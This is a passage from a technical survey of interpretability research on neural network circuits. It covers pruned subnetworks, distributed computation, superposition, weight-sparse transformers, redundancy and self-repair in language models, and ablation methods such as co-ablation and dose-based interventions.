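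The extensive sharing may also just mean that there was little specialised behaviour to find, because the full underwater network had learned a mediocre strategy that performed about equally on all the tasks. Two-thirds of the weights were still in use, so this example gives little support to the idea that a task needs only a small part of a network.

### Which connections recognise a category

Image classifiers suit this kind of analysis because each category has its own output unit. In *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025) extracted a circuit for each of the 1,000 categories recognised by AlexNet, an early image classifier. They scored every connection by its contribution to the category's output unit and removed the lowest-scoring ones. The median circuit reached 85% of the unpruned score with only 5.0%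 of the connections.

Andrade and Konkle (2025) explain the procedure in more detail in a companion paper, *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*. A connection's score is a gradient estimate of its effect, averaged over images, and four images per category were enough for a stable ranking. To test a circuit, they ran the full network but replaced the value of the category's output unit with the one from the pruned circuit. The other 999 output units kept their normal values, so the circuit didn't have to classify images by itself. The test score is the rate at which the network correctly recognises the category, minus the rate at which it reports the category when it is absent.

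The two papers give very different impressions of how much of AlexNet a category needs. In the second, the circuits reached 90.9% of the full network's accuracy on new images, with an average "sparsity" of 45.3%. Andrade and Konkle don't specify whether this is the share of connections kept or removed, but either way the circuits kept roughly half. They stopped pruning once the score had fallen slightly, which may explain much of the difference between the papers. A figure like 5% therefore depends heavily on how large a drop in performance the researcher accepts.

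Pruning at first improved the score, which peaked at a median of 188% of the full network's score, with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between pathways, and that pruning removes some of this interference. A correction that Andrade and Konkle describe may also contribute. Because pruning can shift a unit's overall level of activity, they adjusted each circuit's level to give the highest score, and a similar adjustment might raise the full network's score too. Whatever the cause, a circuit that scores almost twice as high as the full network is a poor description of what the network does.

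Pairs of category circuits in AlexNet shared anywhere from under 1% to over 99% of their connections, so some categories seem to have nearly separate routes through the network, while others use almost the same one. Andrade and Konkle report that most pairs were highly similar. They hope to use these overlaps to predict which categories people will find hard to process at the same time.

### Why a network made one prediction

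A circuit for a whole category can hide differences in how the network recognises individual images. It might recognise one lighter by its flame and another by its shape. *SPADE* (Soltani Moakhar, Iofinova et al., 2023) therefore prunes the network separately for each image being explained. Other researchers have extracted "critical pathways" for single images, and attribution graphs now trace individual responses through language models. SPADE has the narrower purpose of cleaning up a network before applying an existing explanation method to it.

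The procedure begins by making many altered copies of the image, for example by cropping it, masking a patch or changing the colours. The full network processes them all, which gives each layer i a set of inputs X(i) and outputs Y(i). SPADE then looks for a sparse set of weights W that minimises

‖W X(i) − Y(i)‖²

so that the pruned layer's outputs stay close to the original ones on these copies. Since the method searches over all sufficiently sparse sets of weights, the surviving weights can take new values. The result is therefore not strictly a subnetwork in the sense of one with unchanged weights. The full version takes about 16 minutes per image on a ResNet50, and a faster, less exact version takes about 3 seconds when it handles images in batches.

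The researchers tested SPADE on *saliency maps*, which rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a prediction. Such maps are usually impossible to check because nobody knows which pixels mattered, so the researchers trained the network to give a particular wrong label whenever an emoji appeared in the picture. When the network labeled a fox with a heart emoji on it as a goose, they could be confident that the emoji was responsible.

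They scored each map by how consistently it ranked the emoji's pixels above the others, with 100 for a perfect ranking and 50 for chance. Across ten ways of making saliency maps, SPADE raised the average score from 91.01 to 96.55. Ordinary images have no such ground truth, so they added pixels to a blank image in order of importance and measured how quickly the original network's confidence rose. The faster version of SPADE raised the average on this test from 44.18 to 47.20, but it lowered the score of the best-performing method, LIME, from 73.19 to 65.42.

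Next, they tested whether the pruned network helped people. They took 100 misclassified images and, for each, an output unit for either the correct or the predicted category. They generated a picture that excited this unit as strongly as possible, and volunteers used it to judge which of two regions in the original image had activated the unit. The volunteers chose the right region 56.7% of the time with pictures from the full network and 69.8% with pictures from the pruned one. The right region was the one that another saliency method picked out when applied to the full network, so the study measures agreement with that method.

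In both the emoji test and the human study, the reference answer came from the original, unpruned network, so the results are better evidence about that network than a high score on the pruned one would be. They don't show that the pruned network is a circuit, and Soltani Moakhar and colleagues note that they didn't design SPADE to reveal the pathway by which a concept activates a neuron.

### Removing an ability or moving it elsewhere

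Researchers can also edit subnetworks. Csordás and colleagues gave an early demonstration with networks that sort small photographs into ten classes. They trained one mask on all ten classes and another with one class left out. With the second mask, accuracy on the missing class dropped sharply, while accuracy on the others changed little. Without the weights for airplanes, the network tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

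The experiment kept the output layer's connections to the missing class, so the drop in accuracy on that class came from earlier layers. However, when a mask is trained without airplane images, the answer "airplane" is always wrong, so training might remove weights to suppress that answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removal can be selective, but weaker evidence about how the network normally recognises airplanes.

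Later work applied the same idea to facts in language models. *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit et al., 2024) trained masks over frozen weights to look for subnetworks that particular pieces of knowledge depend on. These subnetworks have to be necessary for the knowledge, but they don't have to be sufficient for it.

In *Instilling Inductive Biases with Subnetworks*, Zhang, Lepori and Pavlick (2023) used a subnetwork as the starting point for a new network. Their method, Subtask Induction, finds the weights that perform a useful step, copies them into a new network, and freezes them. Only the other weights, which start at random values, are then trained on the new task. This is meant to give the new network an *inductive bias*, a preference for one solution over others that fit the same training examples.

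They tested it on arithmetic modulo 7. The first network learned to compute a + ab, and the new task was a² + ab. Both include the product ab, so the researchers trained a mask on the first network to find weights that compute ab alone. These made up about 3% to 7% of all the weights.

The training data for the new task included 1,000 deliberately ambiguous examples in which a and b were equal, so a² + ab gave the same answer as 2a² or a² + b². The researchers added varying numbers of examples with unequal inputs and measured how many the network needed to find the right rule. With 1,000 of these, networks that started from the subnetwork were almost perfect, while networks that started with entirely random weights averaged 50.6%.

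This comparison alone doesn't show that the product itself helped, since any weights from a network trained on similar arithmetic might be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore also copied randomly selected weights, taking as many from each layer as the subnetwork had there. Networks given these weights did better than those that started from nothing, but needed on average about six times as much data as Subtask Induction to generalise perfectly. Copying the whole first network worked no better than copying the subnetwork. Zhang and colleagues also report that the method makes image classifiers rely more on shape and less on texture, as people tend to do.

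### When any working subnetwork will do

As a control, Lepori and colleagues repeated their mask training on untrained networks with random weights. The masks still produced subnetworks that performed one step of the puzzle and not the other. A working subnetwork can therefore reveal little about the network it came from, because choosing which of several million weights to keep is itself a powerful form of learning and can create a function that the original network never had.

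Removing these subnetworks gave different results. It left a random ResNet50 at chance on everything, and it often left the random language models better at the step that the subnetwork performed than at the other step. Removing a separable part should have the opposite effect. In three of the six ResNet50 cases, though, the trained networks' results didn't differ significantly from the random networks' results. The researchers also used mask settings on the random networks that they had chosen for the trained ones, which may have exaggerated the difference between the two.

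For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether training or the mask created the function. Subtask Induction needs weights that compute ab and help the new network learn. Even if the first network used those weights for something else, the new one would still benefit, and researchers could measure the benefit from its test accuracy. The distinction also doesn't matter to someone who wants a smaller network to run on cheap hardware, who can test that network directly without knowing how the larger one worked.

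To conclude from subnetwork probing that BERT encodes grammar, researchers need to rule out that the mask or the output layer learned it instead. They do this by comparing scores from trained BERT with scores from random copies. If a subnetwork in trained BERT does far better than one in a random copy, that is evidence that BERT encodes the information, even if it never uses that subnetwork as a unit.

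Explanations such as the name-completion circuit must identify the part that the network relies on. Claims about modularity must too, because they are about how the trained network divides its work. For SPADE, the pruned network has to respond to the same parts of the image as the original, but it doesn't have to show how the original gets from those parts to its output.

Removing knowledge is more demanding in one respect, because the researcher needs to find every route to a fact that the model could use, including rarely used ones. If a backup route is used only on prompts that the researcher didn't try, the edit will wrongly appear to have worked.

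Liu and colleagues hope that subnetworks will make underwater vehicles more efficient to run and reveal how their controllers might fail. For efficiency, they can test whether the smaller controller steers well. To learn how the full controller might fail, they need to know what it depends on. They propose removing connections from the animal inputs in the full network to see whether its behaviour breaks down, but leave that experiment to future work.

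## Computation spread over many units

The first premise, that a task uses a small part of the network, fails when a network relies on *distributed computation*, in which many units each contribute a little. Suppose 200 units each add 0.05 to a margin, for a total of 10. Removing any one unit lowers the margin by 0.5%, to 9.95. An analyst who keeps only the units whose removal lowers the margin by at least 1% will keep none of them, although removing all 200 destroys the behaviour.

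Distributed computation is easy to confuse with redundancy, in which any one of several units could perform the whole computation. For example, a second network might also have a margin of 10, which any one of three units can supply in full. Removing one of them leaves the margin unchanged, so the 1% rule discards all three. The analyst can tell the two networks apart only by removing many units at once.

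| Units removed | Margin with 200 small contributors | Margin with three interchangeable units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| One | 9.95 | 10 |
| All but one | 0.05 | 10 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Redundancy is compatible with the first premise, because each of the three units is a small subnetwork that can do the task alone. The distributed network has no such subnetwork, since keeping 90% of the margin takes 180 units, although any set of 180 works.

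The usual search methods give odd results on such a network. A greedy search that accepts every removal that lowers the margin by less than 0.1 will remove all 200 units one after another and end with a margin of zero. A learned mask that weighs lost margin against a fixed penalty for each unit kept will keep all 200 if the penalty is below 0.05 and none if it is above. The network has no boundary between important and unimportant units for either method to find.

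### When one feature looks like many neurons

Even a large group of neurons can carry something simple. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent more features than they have neurons, so features have to share neurons.

Two neurons, for example, can represent three features. Feature A sets the neurons to (1, 0), B to (−0.5, 0.87) and C to (−0.5, −0.87). To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by that feature's pair of numbers and adds the results. When only A is present, the reading is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C. If the later unit treats negative readings as zero, only A's reading remains. When A and B are both present, they interfere, and the reading for each drops to 0.5. Superposition therefore works best when features rarely occur together.

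A task that needs only feature B still depends on both neurons, and damage to either one also affects other features. In a larger network, one feature might be spread evenly over 200 neurons. If reading it produces a margin of 10, each neuron adds 0.05, as in the first example. Removing neurons one at a time can't distinguish this case from one in which each of the 200 neurons does something different.

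### Pruning a broad network into a narrow one

If each skill had its own neurons, deleting the neurons for unwanted skills would turn a general network into a specialised one. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) investigates how far this works. The researchers were interested in specialised networks because these would be cheaper to run and might have fewer dangerous abilities.

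Michaud and colleagues began with an artificial task whose component skills they knew. The network receives a string of zeros and ones, some of which select a subtask. For each subtask, it must decide whether the number of ones at three particular positions is odd or even. If the input selects several subtasks, the network must decide whether the total number of ones across all their positions is odd or even. The researchers trained networks on two families of subtasks that used different positions, so a network could have kept the skills for each family entirely separate.

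They then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family's combined task. Accuracy tended to fall quickly, but a thousand further training steps restored it even after fairly heavy pruning. That was too little training to learn the task from scratch, so part of the original mechanism must have survived. However, a little training often restored some of the other skill too, so pruning hadn't fully removed it. The skills were much more entangled in some training runs than in others, and in some networks pruning for one skill did eliminate the other.

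Pruning worked better after extra training on the wanted skill with a penalty on whole neurons:

(error on the task) + λ × (sum over neurons of the length of each neuron's weight vector)

The penalty pushes some neurons' weights to zero together, so the skill moves into fewer neurons. Michaud and colleagues could then prune further, and they could no longer recover the unwanted skill. But this training changes the network, so the compact version is weak evidence about how the original did the task.

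Next they pruned MLP neurons from Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, to specialise it in predicting Python code. The error rose quickly even at low levels of pruning. After moderate retraining, randomly pruned networks performed about as well as networks pruned of their lowest-scoring neurons. One would expect the same in the 200-unit network, where the choice of units makes no difference. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the model doesn't seem to have separate "Python" and "non-Python" neurons, or at least none that their scores identify.

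Other explanations are possible. Retraining may have erased a difference that existed immediately after pruning. The scores were gradient estimates that correlated only moderately with the true effects of removal, and the researchers note that a more sophisticated pruning method might do better. Python prediction is also a very broad task, so a model could close brackets with a few neurons and still need most of its neurons for Python as a whole.

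Pruning was still useful even though skills were spread over many units. A pruned and retrained Llama model reached a given error with less data than a small network trained from scratch or one trained to imitate a larger model.

### How many heads it takes to learn from examples

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* examines a narrower behaviour in models that the researchers did not retrain. A typical prompt has twelve sentences, each labelled "foo" or "bar" by some rule, followed by a new sentence for the model to label. In Qwen3-4B, which has 1,152 attention heads, about twenty "writer" heads store the class of each example sentence at its label. About ninety "reader" heads then attend to labels whose stored class matches the new sentence. Another two dozen "brake" heads make the model less likely to choose whichever label came last.

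No single reader has much effect on the margin. Removing the most important one lowered the margin by 0.09, while removing twenty together lowered it by 0.74. Removing twenty random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. The brakes in Llama-3.2-3B were even harder to detect individually. When the researchers removed 288 heads one at a time, no head changed the margin by more than 0.12, but removing the 24 highest-ranked brakes together raised it by 1.90.

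The researchers attribute these large populations to a limit on each head's output. A single reader can already distinguish the two classes weakly, but no head in Qwen directly contributed more than 0.2 to the margin. Replacing the new sentence with one of the other class shifted the margin by 1.33. Each head could change the margin by at most 0.4, by going from 0.2 to −0.2, so a shift of that size requires at least four heads. In practice, 14 heads produced half of the shift and 46 produced 80%.

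Amplifying a few readers did not fully make up for removing the others, so limited output is not the whole reason the computation is spread over many units. On prompts with rare invented words as labels, removing seventeen of twenty readers lowered the margin by 0.89, and quadrupling the output of the remaining three recovered only about half of that. With labels like "foo" and "bar", quadrupling recovered almost nothing. The readers are therefore not duplicates, and the seventeen seem to carry information that the other three lack.

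The researchers also tested whether a chosen set of heads could produce the answer alone. At the final position, where the model answers, they replaced every other head's output with that head's output on another prompt. The table gives the resulting margins in Qwen.

| Heads kept | Rare-word labels | Labels like "foo" and "bar" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.14 | 0.55 |
| 79 chosen heads | 0.67 | 0.27 |
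| Random set of about that size | 0.16 | −0.10 |
| 189 chosen heads | 2.40 | 1.44 |

According to the paper, the 79 heads, 7% of the total, keep about 60% of the margin. The share ranges from 49% to 77%, depending on the labels and on whether the replacement values are resampled or averaged. The random set did far worse, so the computation is spread over a particular group of heads rather than evenly over the network.

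With 189 heads, or 16% of the total, the margin was more than twice that of the intact model, because the heads left out lower the margin on balance. The test also covers only the final step, since the heads ran normally at all earlier positions, including those where the model stores the examples. The result depends on the replacement values too, and with averages taken from ordinary text, the named heads did no better than a random set.

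Part of the margin that the 79 heads fail to reproduce comes from the first twenty layers. Of the 640 heads in those layers, 636 changed the margin by less than 0.02 when removed individually. Removing all the unselected heads in those layers together lowered it by 0.29 for rare words and 0.16 for the other labels, a quarter or slightly more of the full margin. The paper describes this drop as the sum of about six hundred effects of a few thousandths each. This is a real case much like the 200-unit example, and the researchers could not identify a distinct part responsible for the drop.

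The effects of individual heads don't simply add up, so summing single-head scores can badly misjudge what a group does. For the unnamed heads in layers 22 and 23, the individual effects on rare-word prompts summed to a loss of 0.01, but removing the heads together caused a loss of 0.36. Removing some of these heads helped when each was removed alone, but no longer helped once the others were gone.

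Other steps were concentrated in far fewer heads. In Qwen, two heads carried 40% of the effect of changing the new sentence's class, whereas in SmolLM3-3B and Llama that step was spread over many heads. So whether the first premise is true can depend on the step and the model. Model size may also matter, since the strongest reader's effect fell from 22% of the margin to 15% across four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

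### Putting a number on the spread

In *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how distributed a task is by removing every possible combination of units. Their network predicts the properties of 350 animals. One input specifies the animal and another specifies one of 36 kinds of property, such as its category. They treated each kind of property as a task and studied the layer of 24 units that represents the task.

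With 24 units there are about 16.8 million ways to choose which to keep. For each choice, or mask, they measured the network's accuracy p on the task and gave the mask a weight of p/(1 − p), so that successful masks count for more. Dividing by the total turns these weights into probabilities. Each unit then has a probability q that a mask drawn in this way keeps it. For a unit the task needs, q is near 1. It is near 0 for a unit that interferes, and 0.5 for one that makes no difference. The unit's importance is

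importance = 1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

which is 0 at q = 0.5, about 0.53 at q = 0.9, and 1 at either extreme. The sum of the importances over all 24 units is the measure of distributedness.

This measure works for tasks that need several important units, but it fails on the 200-unit example. If the odds of success are e raised to the margin, each unit that adds 0.05 to the margin has a q of about 0.512. The 200 importances then sum to only 0.09, while a single unit supplying the whole margin of 10 would score almost 1, so the network whose computation is more spread out would get the lower score.

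The same probabilities can help detect redundancy. When two units are interchangeable, a mask works if it keeps at least one of them, so whether it must keep one depends on whether it keeps the other. This dependence makes the entropy (uncertainty) of the whole distribution lower than the sum of the separate units' entropies, by about 14% for one isolated pair. Nam and colleagues found an average drop of 4.62% in their network and concluded that its units act mostly independently. With a drop of that size, 24 units could still include about four interchangeable pairs.

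They also calculated how well the masks identify the task. Knowing about one unit typically reduced the uncertainty about the task by about 4.2%, while knowing the whole mask reduced it by 82.6% on average. They took this to mean that the network represents tasks with groups of units. But the low figure for single units is weak evidence, because even a perfectly specialised unit can produce one. With 36 equally likely tasks, a unit that was essential to one and irrelevant to the rest would reduce the uncertainty by only about 3.5%.

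The exact calculation took nearly 100 GPU-hours for this small layer. A trained sampler gave a close approximation with about 1% of the computation, but training it becomes much harder as the number of units grows. Nam and colleagues have not yet shown that the method works on a language model.

### Choosing better units

Computation may appear spread over many units because neurons and heads are the wrong units to study. If superposition spreads one feature over many neurons, an analysis of learned features should find a smaller circuit. Marks and colleagues found smaller circuits with features than with neurons, but much of the difference came from where they had measured the neurons, so superposition doesn't fully explain it.

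The in-context learning study gives a clearer example of a helpful change of units. No single writer head carried more than 5% of the effect, but what the writers added to the residual stream lay along a single direction for each task. The researchers added this direction by hand, at the example labels and at the new sentence, in prompts with a rule about words that the model never learns from examples. Accuracy rose from 50% to 71%. This single direction summarises the output of about twenty heads, but it doesn't explain how they compute that output.

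This reply can succeed too easily. The sum of 200 contributions is itself a direction in the network's activity, so an analyst can always define one "unit" that makes the whole contribution. Such a unit is informative only if it does more than restate the answer, for example by having a recognisable meaning or by helping to predict what happens on other inputs.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* raises the related objection that circuits made of learned features leave out complicated computations that researchers only partly understand, and so may reflect the chosen features as well as the model's own mechanism. Feature circuits are not reliably small either. Fewer than 100 features accounted for most of one small model's verb matching, but the paper describes Marks and colleagues' circuits as having thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of connections. Researchers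 who decompose a network's weights instead of its activity also have to show that the components they find belong to the network.

### Training networks with few connections

A second reply is to train networks that can't easily spread their computation over many units. OpenAI researchers trained weight-sparse transformers on Python code, setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. They gradually kept fewer weights, until about one in 1,000 was left in the sparsest models. A neuron with only a few connections has little opportunity to share a concept with many others.

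They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they used a learned mask to look for the smallest circuit that reached a fixed level of error. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary dense model with a similar error on its training text.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another detects whether it is single or double. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The first premise holds well for all these tasks, since the circuits still worked when the researchers ablated everything else, and performance fell sharply when they ablated the circuits.

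Some circuits were less self-contained than others. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections, of which the circuit uses 9. In the bracket-counting circuit, the six main channels alone have 283 connections, and parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. In the more complex tasks, the models still spread concepts over several nodes that also did other work, though much less than dense models do.

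Making a model sparser without changing its total number of weights produces smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making the model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both, but the sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. The researchers also struggled to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists both the extra computation and the size limit as unsolved problems.

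A compact circuit in a sparse model might also be of little help in understanding an ordinary one, which could do the same task differently. To connect the two, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. The quotation mark result suggests that the models represent the type of mark in corresponding ways, but the dense model could still spread the computation over many more units. The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model's bracket counter also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which is better evidence for a shared mechanism.

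Later work has used weight-sparse models to study other questions. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models of about 416 million parameters to predict steps in formal proofs, and varies their sparsity to measure how this affects claims about circuits. Even in its sparsest models, one weight in 10 is nonzero, which is a much looser limit than one in 1,000.

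Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examined single weights without choosing a task first. They set a weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid at most 25%.

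In the OpenAI model, 15.0% of the sampled nonzero weights reliably passed. The fairest comparison is between a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture, both trained on simple stories, where 9.6% passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the dense one. The dense models also had very few weights with a large individual effect, as expected if their computation is widely spread. Even among the sparse models' most influential weights, only about a quarter passed. By this test, most of the surviving weights have no single, easily described role, though a weight may fail just because the language model didn't find the right rule.

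## Redundant computation that removal tests miss

The second premise, that removing units reveals which ones a task uses, can fail even in a network with two units. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), the input X is 0 or 1, and units A and B each copy it. The output is "A or B", which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so it always equals X when both units are intact. Each unit can be left intact or ablated (set to 0), which gives four cases.

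| Units removed | Units left | Output when X is 1 | Output when X is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | 1 | 0 |
| A | B | 1 | 0 |
| B | A | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | None | 0 | 0 |

Removing either unit alone doesn't change the network's output, so testing one at a time misses both. Each unit also reproduces that output perfectly by itself, so the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} all have perfect faithfulness.

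Choosing the smallest faithful circuit rules out {A, B}, the only circuit that contains everything the network uses, and leaves a tie between {A} and {B}. Since the two units are interchangeable, no rule that treats them alike can break the tie. The paper recommends reporting all the circuits that pass instead of picking one.

Forcing a component to 1 does separate them. When A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. The circuit {B}, which leaves out A, wrongly predicts an output of 0 when X is 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out {A} in the same way, so only {A, B} predicts every result. But this works because the analyst already knows where the two paths are. In a large network, a second path may matter only in some contexts, and the paper treats finding the interventions that expose it as an open problem.

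### Self-repair in language models

In the example, A and B each behave the same whether or not the other is present. In a trained language model, removing one unit can also change what other units do, in ways that partly make up for the loss. Researchers call this *self-repair*. The backup heads in GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit are one example. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation between whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind language model. They named it the *Hydra effect*, after the mythical monster that grew new heads.

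Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair more systematically and concluded that it is noisy and unlikely to have a single cause. Part of it comes from normalisation. Before a unit reads the residual stream, the network rescales the stream to a standard size. If removing a head shrinks the stream from a length of 10 to 8, every remaining contribution counts for 25% more after rescaling, even if no other unit changes its output. Another part comes from neurons in late MLP blocks that normally counteract a head's output and do so less once the head is removed.

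In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the backups mask the effect of removing the name movers in the name-completion task. Removing the three name movers lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so adding those up would miss nearly half of the total.

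The backups' contribution could rise without causing the recovery, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by 0.57 more than when the backups could respond. This confirms that the backups' response supports the margin, but 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 rise in their direct contribution. Other heads may respond when the backups can't.

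### Removing the main units first

Gong and colleagues use this behaviour to search for backups. The analyst supplies a *primary set* S, the units already known to do the task, and the method measures every other unit twice, once with S present and once with S removed. A unit's score is the growth in its effect:

score(u) = size(effect of removing u after S) − size(effect of removing u from the intact network)

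The size of an effect depends on how far the logits move. If v(t) is the change in the logit of token t, p(t) is the probability that the intact model gives that token, and v̄ is the average change weighted by those probabilities, then

size(v) = average over inputs of Σ p(t) × (v(t) − v̄)²

The formula gives more weight to changes in the logits of likely tokens. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the result, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. The formula doesn't use the correct answer, so the method needs no labels.

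The two-path example explains why the second measurement is necessary. For values of 0 and 1, "A or B" is the same as

output = A + B − A × B

Let A be the primary unit and B the backup, and let N be a third unit that also copies X but connects to nothing. When X is 1, B and N both have an activation of 1, and removing either has no effect. The gradient of the output with respect to B is 1 − A, which is 0 while A is present, and the gradient with respect to N is also 0. Any score calculated from these three measurements must therefore be the same for B and N. Once A is removed, removing B changes the output from 1 to 0, while removing N still has no effect.

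Gong and colleagues' proof that measurements of the intact model can miss a fully dormant backup relies on a construction of this kind. The proof covers each unit's own activation, gradient and ablation effect, but it doesn't rule out finding a backup by reading the weights or by removing units in pairs. Real backups also aren't fully dormant. The eight in GPT-2 small contribute 0.57 before any removal, so measurements of the intact model give some sign of them.

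With a single primary unit s, the change in u's effect when s is removed equals the *interaction* between the two, which is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. With three primary units, the change is the sum of seven interactions, one for each way of combining u with one, two or all three of them. The method measures this sum without testing every combination, but interactions with opposite signs can cancel out. Scoring all the heads in GPT-2 small on 48 prompts took 5.7 seconds on one GPU, and scoring those in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took six minutes.

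To test the method, Gong and colleagues ranked the 141 heads other than the three name movers. They measured how often a known backup head ranked above a non-backup head, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Ranking based on | Result |
|---|---|
| Removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient estimate in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
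| Growth between the two removals | 0.941 |

The comparison with 0.758 is the most informative, because that ranking was also made with the primary set removed. That ranking mixes newly important heads with heads that were important all along, and subtracting each head's effect in the intact model separates them. The result also depends on which heads are removed. Gong and colleagues found 16 other sets of three heads that matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the margin and in how far they moved the model's outputs. Using those sets as S gave an average score of only 0.40. Rescaling doesn't explain the result either, since holding the normalisation fixed raised the score from 0.941 to 0.983.

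However, the list of known backups favours this kind of method. Wang and colleagues identified them by removing the name movers and looking for heads that took over, which is close to what the new score measures. A simpler score that tracks each head's direct contribution to the right name before and after removal, much as Wang and colleagues did, reached 0.971. A gradient version of the comparison reached 0.938. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from comparing heads before and after removal, rather than from this particular formula.

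A test that doesn't use the list is more persuasive. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers again and froze the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model. The margin fell by 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they froze the eight known backups and 0.27 when they froze random heads, although the random result varied widely. Heads other than the known backups may therefore also support the margin after a removal.

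To test whether adding these heads makes the circuit more complete, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers from both the full model and the circuit and measured how much margin each lost. They defined incompleteness as the difference between the two losses. The circuit without backups scored 0.47. Adding the top eight heads reduced this to 0.24, while adding random heads gave 0.50. But adding heads chosen by the simpler ranking, by effect after removal, reduced it to 0.18, even though that ranking was much worse at finding the known backups, so a circuit can match the full model's loss of margin without containing the heads responsible for it.

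Gong and colleagues therefore also tested removing the chosen heads. They removed the name movers together with each set of eight, and measured how far the margin was from the margin after removing the name movers and the known backups. The distance was 0.99 for their method, 1.71 for the simpler ranking and 1.24 for random heads. A distance of 0.99 is only slightly better than the result for random heads, and is large compared with the original margin of 2.57, though they describe it as a close match. The match was better for the model's whole output distribution, where the distance was 0.17 for their method and 0.47 for random heads.

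The evidence is weaker beyond this circuit. In 11 of 12 further tests, heads with higher scores tended to contribute more to the recovery, but the average rank agreement was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. Circuits completed by this method beat randomly completed ones in all eight other models tested. In five of those models, they also beat circuits completed with the model's next most important heads of the same type. The method also requires the analyst to choose the primary set. On a task that nobody has studied, a removal test may be the only way to find that set, and self-repair may already have distorted the test's result.

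### Opposition that ends when a unit is removed

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, explain self-repair differently. They argue that the units that seem to compensate for a removal were already counteracting the removed unit in the intact network, and that the removal ends this opposition rather than switching them on.

Suppose one unit adds 3 to a margin, a second always subtracts a third of whatever the first adds, and the rest of the network adds 1. The margin is 3 − 1 + 1 = 3. Removing the first unit takes away the 3 it adds but also the 1 that the second unit subtracts, so the margin falls by only 2, to 1. This looks like self-repair, although no other unit has taken over the first unit's function.

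A single removal can't distinguish this from a backup that switches on, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the size of the disturbance. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether factual statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons, which they called the *core*, accounted for just over half of the total effect on the verdict. They paired every true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted, and set each core neuron's activation to

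a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

Here m is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. The *dose* λ is 1 when the neuron has its normal value, 0 at the midpoint, and −1 when it has the value it takes on the other statement.

Ablating the core always applies some dose, but the researcher doesn't choose it. If a neuron has an activation of 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one, the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to 0 is a dose of −2 on the true statement, which takes it well past the false statement's value. On the false statement it is a dose of +2, which doubles the signal instead of removing it. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but the dose can be far from 0 for individual pairs.

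At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much every later unit contributed to the right verdict. They replaced the unit's activation with its value on the other statement, under the matching dose, and recorded the loss of margin. They fitted a straight line to these contributions:

E(λ) = own + γ × λ

The slope γ measures how the unit's contribution depends on the core. A unit with negative γ, called a *counterweight*, contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with positive γ, called a *relay*, passes on some of the core's signal. One counterweight in Gemma shifts gradually from opposing the verdict to supporting it as the dose falls. Averaging the fitted lines for true and false statements gives a contribution of −0.94 at the normal dose, −0.22 at the midpoint and +0.51 at a dose of −1.

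Ahmad and colleagues examined 81 later units, of which 68 followed the law in the sense that their slope was reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. These proportions may not hold for the models as a whole, because the team had picked units whose output weights promote or suppress words about truth and falsehood. A nonzero slope also shows only that a unit responds to the core, not that its response is linear.

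A straight line fitted to the contributions at three doses also predicted those at two doses in between, accounting for 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. But a curve through the same three doses predicted them better, so the straight line is an approximation. It also holds only for doses between −1 and 1, because the response levels off outside that range.

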